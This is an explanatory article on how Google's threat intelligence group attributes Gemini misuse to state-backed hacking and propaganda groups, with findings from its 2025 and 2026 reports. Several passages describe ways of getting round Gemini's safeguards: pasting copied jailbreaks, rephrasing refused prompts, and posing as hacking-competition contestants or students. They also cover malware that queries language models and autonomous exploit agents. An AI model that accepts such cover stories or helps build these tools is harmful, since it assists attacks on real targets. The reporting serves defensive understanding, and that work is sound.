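# Google Threat Intelligence Group's attribution of Gemini misuse to state-backed hacking groups

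## How does Google decide that a Gemini user works for a government?

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) named hacking groups and propaganda operations backed by Iran, China, North Korea and Russia as users of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The report concluded that Gemini helped these groups work faster but gave them no new capabilities. Google published further findings in November 2025 and updated them in February 2026 in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

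Gemini is a chatbot that uses a large language model to answer users' requests, or prompts, with text such as explanations, translations or computer code. People who hack for a government do not disclose this when they open an account, so Google has to work out who they are from other evidence. Security analysts use the term attribution for the judgment that a given person, group or government is behind an activity.

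Google's analysts looked for users linked to advanced persistent threats (APTs) or information operations (IOs). An APT is a government-backed hacking group, which may spy on its targets or destroy their systems. An IO is a coordinated and deceptive attempt to influence people online, for example through fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks both. It combines Google's Threat Analysis Group, which had long followed state hackers across the company's services, with the intelligence team of Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after they are hacked.

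### How Google came to name governments

Google's practice of publicly disclosing attacks goes back to *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, on 12 January 2010. Drummond wrote that intruders had stolen intellectual property from Google in an attack detected in mid-December, and that they had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed one of their main aims was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but no message text.

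Drummond described the attack as "originating from China" but did not directly accuse the Chinese government. Google's response was still aimed at Beijing. It said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and on 22 March it announced that it was redirecting Google.cn visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. In a later speech, Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, called it an attack "attributed to the Chinese government", without saying who had attributed it. He credited the episode with teaching Google to be open about such attacks.

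In January 2010, Mandiant, then an independent company, said that the Chinese government might be authorizing intrusions but that nobody could tell how far it was involved. In Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), the firm reversed itself and tied one group, which it called APT1, to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, in the Pudong area of Shanghai. Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, explained that the firm published because observers could always dismiss the intrusions as uncoordinated or merely criminal unless there was a solid connection to China.

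Mandiant linked APT1 to break-ins at 141 organizations since 2006. Over two years, it watched the intruders log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97% of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Of the 832 internet addresses they logged in from, 817 were Chinese. Mandiant traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served Pudong.

It also traced individuals. In January 2004, a visitor to a Chinese military web forum asked a professor whether China had "cyber troops". The visitor's profile listed an email address that began with "uglygorilla", and the same address appeared later that year in the registration of a web domain that APT1 went on to use. A user named "uglygorilla" on a Chinese site for software developers gave his real name as Wang Dong.

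None of this evidence showed that the hackers belonged to the army unit. Mandiant inferred that link because APT1 and Unit 61398 had similar targets, skills and scale, and were in the same neighborhood. Mandiant argued that either APT1 was the unit, or some other secret organization of Chinese speakers had been running an enormous spying campaign for years "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

Securosis' *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open* welcomed the release because critics had faulted Mandiant for blaming China without showing its evidence. Other readers thought the firm had claimed too much. Carr, in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*, had no doubt that China spied on a massive scale, but he objected to Mandiant's method. He argued that an intelligence agency would have listed every rival explanation and tried to disprove each one, whereas Mandiant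 had gathered support for the explanation it favored. After a call with three Mandiant executives, Carr granted that they had considered some alternatives, but he still found the argument from location weak. NEC, Intel and many other technology companies had offices within eight miles of the unit, and an address that Mandiant had placed "across the river" from it was 33 kilometers away.

The Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and cybersecurity* (2013) similarly accepted that an organized group was working from Pudong, probably with at least the government's tacit approval, but called most of the links to the unit "indirect and inferential". In both China and the United States, people move between the army and its contractors. Thinkst (2013), a security company, objected to the earlier step of identifying APT1 as a group. Mandiant had conceded that one shared marker was not enough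 to identify APT1 but had never said how many would be, so outsiders could not reproduce the grouping.

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five men, including Wang Dong, as officers of Unit 61398. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the 31 counts concerned five companies and a labor union, and were the first charges of their kind against a state actor. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks*, Carlin presented the charges as an answer to Chinese officials, who had challenged the United States to produce evidence that would stand up in court. The indictment gave real support to the weakest part of Mandiant's case, because the FBI's investigation had identified the same unit and one of the same men. The department noted that the charges were still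 accusations, and only a trial could have tested them.

Google agreed in March 2022 to buy Mandiant for $5.4 billion, according to Fortune's *Google buys cybersecurity firm Mandiant for $5.4 billion* (2022), and announced the completion of the purchase on 12 September (Google, 2022). Mandiant's analysts did not immediately merge with Google's Threat Analysis Group. As late as September 2024, Blum and Vanderlee (2024) presented a post on threats to Mexico as the joint work of the two teams. Google published the January 2025 report under GTIG's name.

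### From a break-in to a prompt

Attribution begins with break-ins, usually long before anyone looks at a chatbot. Intruders leave traces, such as the internet addresses they connect from, the subject lines of the emails they use to trick employees, the names and timestamps of their files, and the server their malware connects to. Analysts compare these traces, along with the intruders' targets and working habits, and group break-ins that have enough in common into one cluster.

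Some traces are stronger evidence than others. An appendix to Mandiant's APT1 report gives the example of HTRAN, a tool for relaying traffic that anyone can find on the internet, so its presence identifies nobody. A custom-built backdoor that analysts have seen nowhere else is much stronger evidence, though generally still not enough alone. Mandiant required proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" before assigning two intrusions to the same group. Attribution is still difficult because groups share malware, intruders move between groups, and a private citizen can work for hire for several of them.

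A new cluster gets a provisional label, usually UNC (for "uncategorized") and a number. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, explained that this lets Mandiant warn people about a cluster before it knows who is behind it. Shortly after the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which hackers reached their victims through a software supplier, Mandiant published what it knew about a cluster it called UNC2452. It merged the cluster into APT29, a Russian group, many months later. Collier and Ronis call clustering "tactical" attribution, profiling a cluster's skills and motives "operational" attribution, and naming a person or sponsor "strategic" attribution. Most work in the industry stops at clustering. Unit 42, the research arm of the rival firm Palo Alto Networks, uses a similar progression from activity cluster to temporary group to named actor. When it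 introduced the system, it admitted that attribution has traditionally been considered "more art than science".

The next label for well-established state groups used to be an APT number. On 24 July 2026, in *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) began replacing these numbers with two-word names whose second word indicates the country: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, and RELIC for Russia. APT42, an Iranian group that features prominently in the Gemini reports, is now CALANQUE ION. GTIG still uses UNC labels, and the old APT numbers still appear in earlier publications.

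GTIG has said little publicly about how it then links a known group to a Gemini account. It wrote only that it follows state hackers and their infrastructure through "a wide variety of technical signals," which it did not list, and that it can correlate those signals with activity on Google's platforms.

The APT1 report contains an example of a possible signal. Mandiant watched an APT1 operator it called DOTA register for a Google service from a hacked computer. Google sent a verification code to a Shanghai mobile number, and he entered it within seconds. Mandiant could see the registration only because it was observing the hacked machine, but Google would have had the phone number in its account records. Now that Mandiant is part of Google, analysts can combine both kinds of evidence. A phone number, a recovery address or a login from a known attack server could each link an intrusion to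 an account. Any claim that GTIG used these particular signals for Gemini would be a guess.

Analysts read the prompts only after that, using a language model to help them get through the volume. GTIG started from hackers it already knew, rather than searching all of Gemini's traffic for suspicious questions. It would therefore miss a state hacker whom nobody had tracked, or one who had kept a Gemini account entirely separate from his other work.

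### Three inferences and one networking tool

A claim such as "a Chinese government-backed group used Gemini to prepare an attack" depends on three inferences, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right: that the account belongs to the group, that the group works for the government, and that the prompt was used to prepare an attack.

In one case from the January 2025 report, hackers whom GTIG identified as backed by China asked Gemini for commands to manage Active Directory, the system many organizations use to control their Windows users and computers. They also asked for help with a problem they were having with Impacket, a Python tool for working with network protocols. Either request could come from an administrator doing routine work or from an intruder trying to get further into a network. GTIG acknowledged that Impacket is commonly used for benign purposes, but wrote that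 the context of the user made the malicious purpose clear.

GTIG must have matched the Gemini account to a group it was already tracking, using signals it has not described. Such matches can mislead when groups share servers or when unrelated people use the same relay. Carr noted in 2013 that some of the free relay servers in China overlapped with the address ranges in the APT1 report. GTIG had linked the group to Beijing in earlier investigations, without evidence from Gemini, so that link has whatever strengths and weaknesses those investigations had.

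In the Impacket case, GTIG inferred the user's purpose from the user's identity. Nothing in the request, as GTIG described it, pointed to an attack. If GTIG was wrong to link the account to the group, there is no evidence of misuse, only of someone having trouble with a Python tool.

Doubt also adds up across the links, so an analyst can be confident in each one but less confident in the whole attribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 90% sure of the first link, 90% sure of the second if the first holds, and 90% sure of the third if both do. The chance that all three links hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The first two figures may be far higher for a group that analysts have followed for a decade.

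GTIG sometimes had evidence of a user's purpose from outside the chat. North Korean hackers asked Gemini about particular companies, including some that the same group had already tried to break into, in campaigns that Google had detected. Another North Korean group drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries, which GTIG admitted would be typical of any job seeker. It judged the activity "likely related" to a known scheme in which North Koreans take remote technology jobs under false identities and send their wages to the regime. That reading is plausible because the scheme is well documented, but it again depends on knowing who was asking. GTIG did not always presume an attack, and when a Chinese group had Gemini turn compiled Python code back into readable form, it wrote that the objective was unclear.

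### What the wording commits Google to

GTIG's terms are easier to follow with the three inferences in mind, because the same hedge can apply to different ones. "Government-backed" states the second inference, that a state is behind the group, without hedging. The term doesn't specify whether the hackers are serving officers or contractors, which was the Internet Governance Project's question about APT1. For propaganda, the January 2025 report uses looser terms, such as "PRC-linked" (for the People's Republic of China) and "pro-China". It classifies one operation as Russian because of its link to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government.

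"Nexus" is vaguer than "government-backed". It signals an unspecified connection to a country, and it often comes with "suspected". *An Offer You Can Refuse* (Galli, Ion and colleagues, 2024) described the cluster UNC2970 as "suspected to have a North Korea nexus", and *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used "suspected Iran-nexus espionage activity" in connection with UNC1549. Both clusters had a suspected country while they still had provisional labels. Collier and Ronis advise analysts to keep confidence separate from specificity, because a team may be very sure that Russia sponsored an operation and much less sure which Russian group carried it out.

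"Suspected" also has a narrower, technical sense. *Suspected Attribution*, a help page for users of Google Threat Intelligence's product, defines three grades of attribution. "Confirmed" means full confidence, "Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" means low confidence, perhaps based on a single overlap. The grades measure confidence that a piece of activity belongs to a group, not that the group belongs to a government, so activity can be "Confirmed" as the work of a UNC cluster that nobody has tied to any state.

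GTIG uses "likely", in phrases such as "likely associated with" or "likely related to", for judgments it considers probable but has not established. The word can apply to any of the three links. In the job-seeking case, GTIG applied it to the purpose but stated the group's tie to North Korea without a hedge. The January 2025 report gives no confidence level for the match between a Gemini account and a group. It uses the phrase "high confidence" only once, for a forecast that North Korean hackers will remain interested in AI.

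## What did the January 2025 report find?

Google Threat Intelligence Group studied the prompts that state-backed groups it was already tracking had sent to the Gemini web application, to learn how such groups were using AI and whether any of that use amounted to a new kind of attack. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* cites a Google spokesperson as saying that the research ran over the course of 2024. Google's *AI and security* (2025) presented the results on 29 January 2025, with recommendations to policymakers on how the United States could keep its lead in AI.

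GTIG distinguished between asking a model for help with an attack, such as writing a phishing email, and instructing it to carry out part of the attack, such as finding and stealing sensitive data. Nearly all the misuse GTIG saw consisted of requests for help.

Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but the report gives details for only four.

| Country | Hacking groups | Propaganda groups | What GTIG disclosed about volume |
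|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | 8 | Heaviest use in both categories |
| China | More than 20 | 3 | High use by hacking groups |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed | No figure |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | "Limited" use by hacking groups |

The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) put the total at over 57 groups, which is the sum of these counts.

### The hacking groups

APT42 accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hacking groups' use of Gemini. It specializes in phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). APT42 looked up individual policy and defense experts, tailored text to a US defense organization, and asked for translations into fluent English. It also asked for a list of critical software vulnerabilities from 2023. Other Iranian groups asked about jamming F-35 fighter jets and satellite signals, which is closer to ordinary military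 research than to hacking.

The Chinese groups' prompts resembled those of an IT administrator. One group asked how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network, how to read Windows event logs remotely, and how to find the IP addresses of a network's administrators. GTIG thought many such requests were meant to help intruders get further into a network they had already entered. Chinese groups also researched targets, looking for the US government's network ranges, public information about US intelligence personnel, and the domain names of organizations, mostly government agencies, in eight countries.

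North Korean groups asked about companies in 13 countries and about the location and security of South Korean nuclear power plants. Gemini answered the plant questions with facts available through a search engine. One group asked repeatedly for C++ code to record from a webcam, which GTIG thought might reflect frustration with the answers. Another group got short pieces of code to detect whether a program is running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Malware often makes this check because analysts use virtual machines to examine suspicious files safely.

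The cover letters and salary questions fit a scheme that GTIG says involves thousands of North Korean workers and has affected hundreds of US companies. GTIG also had some evidence from outside Gemini, having found that the workers held accounts on AI writing tools and with a company that hires people to train AI models.

GTIG identified only three Russian hacking groups using Gemini, and most of their use appeared benign. One group asked Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language, add encryption to some code, and explain how some public malicious code worked. GTIG did not know why the Russian groups used Gemini so little. It suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian models or models on their own computers, or favoring other Western chatbots. In any of these cases, they could still be using AI heavily elsewhere.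 Four Russian propaganda groups used Gemini, so the fear of monitoring was not universal.

### The propaganda groups

Iran accounted for three quarters of all prompts from information operations. Its groups asked Gemini for catchy headlines, text that ranks well in search engines, and translations that read like a native English speaker's writing. They also asked it to rewrite text about immigration and crime in a particular style or tone, and to draft a report critical of Bahrain.

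About three quarters of the Chinese activity came from DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China group that GTIG calls the most prolific propaganda operation it tracks. DRAGONBRIDGE mostly used Gemini to look up information, such as the features of social media platforms and current events in the United States and Taiwan. It used Gemini to write articles in only a handful of cases.

Half of the Russian activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, the operation linked to the consulting firm. About 40% came from people associated with organizations that Yevgeny Prigozhin used to control. Prigozhin, a businessman, led the Wagner mercenary company in a mutiny in June 2023 and died two months later. Wahlstrom, Mainor and Kapellmann Zafra (2024) found in *Life After Death?* that influence campaigns linked to him continued after his death. The Russian groups mostly used Gemini for general research, but they also used it to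 rewrite headlines and plan social media campaigns. Some asked about tools for building chatbots, which GTIG took as a possible sign that they wanted to run AI on infrastructure they controlled.

The report includes a little evidence about the results of propaganda made with AI. DRAGONBRIDGE had used another company's AI service since 2022 to make videos with artificial news presenters, and GTIG found that these videos did not attract significantly more engagement from real viewers. Google also shut down the channels as soon as it found them, which would have limited their audience anyway. The report has no comparable evidence for anything the groups wrote with Gemini.

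### Faster, but not new

GTIG concluded that the groups were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". In other words, Gemini was helping them do what they could already do faster or in greater volume, but they were not yet using it to develop abilities they had lacked before.

The main evidence was that the requests were ordinary. In a statement to TechTarget, GTIG said that the groups had researched previously published techniques for avoiding detection, moving through networks and gaining higher privileges. Their questions about vulnerabilities focused on ones that were already public. *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) emphasized that GTIG had not seen hackers use AI to discover new flaws, but cautioned that this could change.

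GTIG also reported that attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards were crude and unsuccessful. A few users copied jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) from public websites and added a request, such as basic instructions to create ransomware. Others rephrased a refused prompt or sent it again. In one case, a hacking group pasted in a jailbreak and asked for code to convert data from one format to another. Gemini wrote the code in Python but refused to write it in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group then used another jailbreak to ask for a tool that would knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

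Gemini also refused many openly malicious requests that came without a jailbreak. It did not help users with advanced phishing of Gmail users, a program to steal data from the Chrome browser, or ways to evade Google's checks on new accounts. GTIG wrote that Gemini's responses to these requests contained nothing that could plausibly be used in a successful attack. That statement does not cover every request in the report, since Gemini gave code for detecting virtual machines to a North Korean group.

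Alex Delamotte of the security firm SentinelOne similarly told TechTarget that GTIG's findings matched what she and other researchers had seen, but that hackers can get plenty of useful code without asking for anything a safeguard would block. Her example was the Chinese request for code to read Windows event logs. The refusals therefore show that Gemini blocked some openly malicious requests, but are little evidence of how much it helped with the rest.

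GTIG compared generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two standard toolkits that security testers and criminals use. Metasploit supplies ready-made code for exploiting known vulnerabilities, and Cobalt Strike helps its user control computers after a break-in. Skilled hackers don't need either toolkit, but both save them work. GTIG wrote that for less skilled hackers, AI is also a learning tool that helps them build tools and adopt existing techniques more quickly.

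This last point complicates the finding, because a technique that is well known among hackers can still be new to a particular group. If a weak group used Gemini to write its first working malware, it would gain a new capability even if the malware contained nothing original. GTIG was looking for "novel or unique" techniques, and its evidence is much better suited to finding those than to showing whether a group had learned to do something new. That would require comparing the group's skills before and after it started using Gemini, which the report does not do.

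### How much the data can show

Because GTIG started from known groups, it could be fairly confident that the prompts it read came from real hackers. But the sample probably leans toward careless hackers, who may also have been less inventive with AI than those who kept their Gemini accounts separate. The same problem affects the evidence on jailbreaks, because an analyst can easily recognize a jailbreak copied from a public website but may miss a plausible cover story. In its November 2025 update, GTIG reported that users who posed as contestants in a hacking competition had obtained information Gemini would otherwise have withheld.

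The study also covered only Google's Gemini chatbot, and only the version that people use through a website or app. An attacker who wanted to build AI into malware would use an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. Russian malware described in the same November update got its commands this way from a non-Google model, so a study of the Gemini web application would not have caught it.

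*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers used AI to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. The pattern was therefore probably not unique to Gemini. But each company studied only accounts it had caught on its own service, so all three could have missed careful users and anyone running a model privately.

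The report's figures are hard to interpret because it gives shares without totals. APT42 accounted for 30% of Iranian use, which could mean dozens of prompts or thousands. DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for three quarters of Chinese propaganda activity, but Iran sent three quarters of all propaganda prompts, which leaves at most a quarter for China. If activity is measured in prompts, DRAGONBRIDGE sent at most about 19% of all propaganda prompts (0.75 × 0.25).

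A Google DeepMind paper gives some idea of the scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analyzes over 12,000 instances, catalogued by GTIG, of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks. It lists the Gemini misuse data among its sources, but it does not define an instance or break the number down by country, so the figure cannot simply be used as the total missing from GTIG's report.

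Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, allowing up to 30 commands for each. The model solved 11: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

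This test helps interpret GTIG's data, which fit several explanations. Hackers might have produced nothing new because Gemini was not good enough, because its safeguards stopped them, or because they never asked for anything ambitious. The test supports the first explanation, at least for that model working alone, but does not rule out the other two. A skilled person using the model might also have got further.

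GTIG has even less evidence about results. It mostly lists what people asked for, often without saying whether Gemini answered or whether the answer worked. The report does not trace any successful break-in to help from Gemini. The overlap between the North Korean hackers' questions and their targets shows only that the questions were relevant to their work.

GTIG also did not measure the productivity gain, which would require comparing similar people working with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models while attempting the same five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Researchers can't run such a trial on state-backed hackers, but running one with professional security testers would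 be feasible. GTIG instead inferred the gain from the kinds of help people sought. That is reasonable, since people rarely keep using a tool that wastes their time, but it can't show whether a group saved an hour a week or doubled its output.

The size of the gain matters because attacks that take fewer resources can do a lot of damage without being new. Rodriguez and colleagues argued that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a steep fall in the time, money or expertise needed for some stages of an attack. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. On average, the experts estimated that preparing the malware and other tools would take about 36% of the resources, and researching the target about 19%. Many of the requests in GTIG's report were for help with these stages.

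GTIG limited its conclusion to the models of the time, writing that "current LLMs on their own" were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It expected the threat to change as attackers adopted newer systems. In April 2025, GTIG head Joyce (2025) repeated the finding in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* and called much of the public discussion of AI threats "overly alarmist". By November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a shift to autonomous attacks.

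## Has the finding of productivity without new capabilities held up?

The January 2025 finding has held up fairly well for state-backed groups' use of Gemini, but much less well for attackers in general. In its next five updates, GTIG described malware that gets its commands from a language model, a previously unknown software flaw that criminals probably found with AI, and a system that turned security patches into attacks without a person directing it. None of these cases combined a state-backed group, Gemini and a capability new to attackers generally.

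| Update | Case | A state? | Gemini? | A new capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | PROMPTSTEAL, malware that gets commands from a model | Yes, Russia | No, Qwen | New method, familiar result |
| November 2025 | PROMPTFLUX, malware meant to rewrite itself | Unknown | Yes | New method, but unfinished |
| February 2026 | Temp.HEX's research on people in Pakistan | Yes, China | Yes, with other tools | No |
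| February 2026 | UNC6418's research for a phishing campaign | Unknown | Yes | No |
| May 2026 | Attack code for an unknown flaw | No, criminals | Probably not | Yes, if AI found the flaw |
| May 2026 | APT45's automated work on known flaws | Yes, North Korea | Not stated | Mainly in scale |
| May 2026 | APT27's tool for managing a relay network | Yes, China | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | Credential theft in under six hours | No, criminals | Unclear | In speed and automation |
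| November 2026 | exploit_agent, automatic attacks based on patches | Unknown, Russian speakers | Unclear | In automation |

### Malware that queries a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. Some of the new programs sent requests to a language model while running and acted on the replies, whereas malware normally carries its instructions in its own code. GTIG listed five malware families with AI features. It had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

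In June 2025, GTIG found the Russian government-backed group APT28 using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it requested commands from Qwen, a Chinese model hosted on the Hugging Face platform, and ran them. It then sent documents and information about the computer to the attackers. This was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, but the result was not new. Spies have used malware to copy documents for decades, and APT28 could have written the commands into the program itself.

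The PROMPTFLUX malware used the Gemini API and was meant to obtain new versions of its own code that antivirus software would not recognize. But GTIG found the self-rewriting function switched off in samples it examined, and judged that the malware could not yet compromise a computer or network. GTIG did not attribute PROMPTFLUX to anyone, though the file names suggested that its creator was financially motivated.

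The technology news site Ars Technica objected that the malware worked poorly and that defenders could easily detect it. This criticism of the announcement is fair, especially for PROMPTFLUX, but it weakens the narrower claim about PROMPTSTEAL less, since a government-backed group had chosen to use that malware in a war. GTIG had also included caveats, calling the techniques "still nascent" and writing that it was only starting to see such activity. Google's shorter announcement used weaker language than GTIG's summary, describing attackers as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations" rather than "deploying" new malware.

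Most of what state-backed groups did with Gemini itself still looked like the activity in the January report. One suspected Chinese group asked Gemini for help at several stages of an intrusion, including with cloud systems it did not know well. GTIG classed this as productivity, which is debatable because attacking those systems may have been a new ability for this group.

TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group also known as MuddyWater, is harder to reconcile with the January finding. It had relied on publicly available tools and was now developing its own malware, with Gemini as a research aid. GTIG called this "an evolution in the group's capability" but did not establish whether the group could have managed without Gemini. The group also exposed itself by pasting into Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign.

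Both TEMP.Zagros and a China-linked group had found a better way around refusals than the copied jailbreaks of 2024. The China-linked group asked Gemini about weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the group presented the problem as part of a hacking competition and got useful information. It later used the same excuse for phishing and other tasks. TEMP.Zagros claimed to be a student or to be writing a paper. Google closed the accounts and said it had strengthened the model against such requests, but these cases are evidence against reading the January report to mean that the safeguards had held the groups back.

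### From prompts to real operations

GTIG was more cautious in its February 2026 update, writing that it had not yet seen hacking or propaganda groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is a higher bar than the "novel capabilities" of January 2025, because a group could do something new to it, or even new to everyone, without altering the whole threat landscape. The February statement therefore does not quite confirm the earlier one.

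The main advance in February was that GTIG could now link some groups' questions to Gemini with their later operations. UNC6418, a cluster GTIG had not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterward, it targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defense sector.

The link between Gemini use and an attack was looser for Temp.HEX, a group based in China. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information about individuals, including people in Pakistan, and about separatist organizations in several countries. GTIG did not see the group attack those people, but the group's next campaign included similar targets in Pakistan. Both cases show that at least some of the prompts were preparation for real operations, but not that the attacks depended on Gemini, since a person with a search engine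 and enough time can also find email addresses.

Other groups were using Gemini routinely. UNC795, another Chinese group, used it several days a week for help with code. According to GTIG, Gemini refused to help the group build prohibited tools. The group also tried to build an AI system to inspect code for weaknesses. APT31, also Chinese, posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyze test results and draft plans for probing specific targets in the United States. GTIG found no successful automation of propaganda, and it had not found the text that propaganda groups produced with Gemini in circulation.

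The February update also covered HONESTCUE, malware that obtained part of its code from Gemini while running. GTIG could not link it to any known group and suspected one person or a small team of modest skill. Requests like this one, which was harmless in itself, are difficult to refuse without knowing that the reply will go into malware.

### An unknown flaw and thousands of prompts

In May 2026, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. This one let an intruder who already had a valid password bypass the second login check on a popular administration tool. Prominent criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. GTIG alerted the software's maker and thought it might have stopped the exploit from being used.

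This comes closest to contradicting the January 2025 report, in which hackers' questions about vulnerabilities focused on publicly known ones. But the attackers were criminals, and GTIG did not believe they had used Gemini.

GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The evidence is stronger for the exploit. The script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score, all typical of code from a language model. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. As evidence that AI had helped find the flaw, GTIG cited the type of flaw. The developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because they don't cause crashes. Language models are better than scanners at noticing when code contradicts its developer's intentions,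 but so are good human reviewers, so AI's role in the discovery is likely but not certain.

The state-backed cases in the same update involved more familiar work. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model GTIG did not name, to analyze known vulnerabilities and check whether published attack code worked. GTIG wrote that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". On that account, APT45 could already do each piece of the work but could not have done all of it without AI, so "productivity" is a rather weak description.

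APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up development of a program that probably managed a relay network, which passes traffic through other people's devices to hide where an attack comes from. GTIG inferred this purpose from the program's settings, which supported routers and mobile internet devices and sent traffic through three relays. An ordinary privacy service typically uses one. State hackers were using relay networks long before Gemini, so this is a clear case of faster work on an existing kind of tool.

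There were also signs that hackers were starting to delegate work to AI rather than just ask it for advice. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, to probe a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents could choose among scanning tools and check the weaknesses they found. GTIG also described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used Gemini to interpret what was on a phone's screen and operate the phone. PROMPTSPY is a better example than PROMPTFLUX of Gemini carrying out part of an attack, but GTIG did not link it to a state.

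### Agents take over more of the attack

By September 2026, criminals had gone further with agents than the state-backed groups GTIG described. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covered a financially motivated attacker who stole thousands of third-party login credentials. The attacker broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure and, as CyberInsider reported, combined an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions for the agents. The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours. The September update also described a China-linked attempt to build an agent, which stalled.

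In *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, Ticong (2026) reported that China-linked hackers were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into, which gave them free computing power and reduced outside monitoring. If the more capable groups move their most ambitious work off Gemini in this way, their remaining use of it could appear to bring only productivity gains indefinitely.

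On 16 November 2026, GTIG described a fully autonomous attack system that had been used against real targets. Two months earlier, it had still not seen one, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). GTIG found the framework, which it called exploit_agent, on an exposed server. exploit_agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, which can reveal the weakness that remains on computers without the update. It then used several language models to draft an exploit and ran the exploit automatically.

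The operators were interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG described them as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. Otto (2026) noted in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that GTIG named no group or state. That restraint was sensible, since people in many countries write Russian, including many criminals. Riley said the attackers used a mixture of frontier models and models they ran themselves, which leaves open whether they used Gemini.

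The same server held data from victims, so the attackers had evidently done more than test the system. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, and the attackers may have used those to hack some of the victims.

Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", and GTIG rated the threat from AI at Stage 5 on its numbered scale. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, explained that at Stage 5, AI models have carried out multiple steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The steps of an attack include researching a target, breaking in and stealing data.

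The definition does not fit well with an attack that supposedly had no human in the loop. Most likely, people set up exploit_agent and gave it access to the models but did not direct or approve each attack. In any case, Stage 5 is a more modest claim than the slogan, since it does not mean that AI chooses its own goals or that people are no longer involved.

The state-backed activity in the November update was less dramatic. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyze stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Otto reported that a China-linked group was also building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. The intruder in the aerospace case used CAIRN, a publicly available framework of AI agents, but neither Otto nor Riley linked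 that intruder to a state.

Riley reported that a commercial contractor was using Gemini's API to help build a propaganda platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. That would be a large increase in scale for whoever hired the contractor, but the number is only the platform's intended size and doesn't show whether anyone would have believed the accounts.

### When faster becomes new

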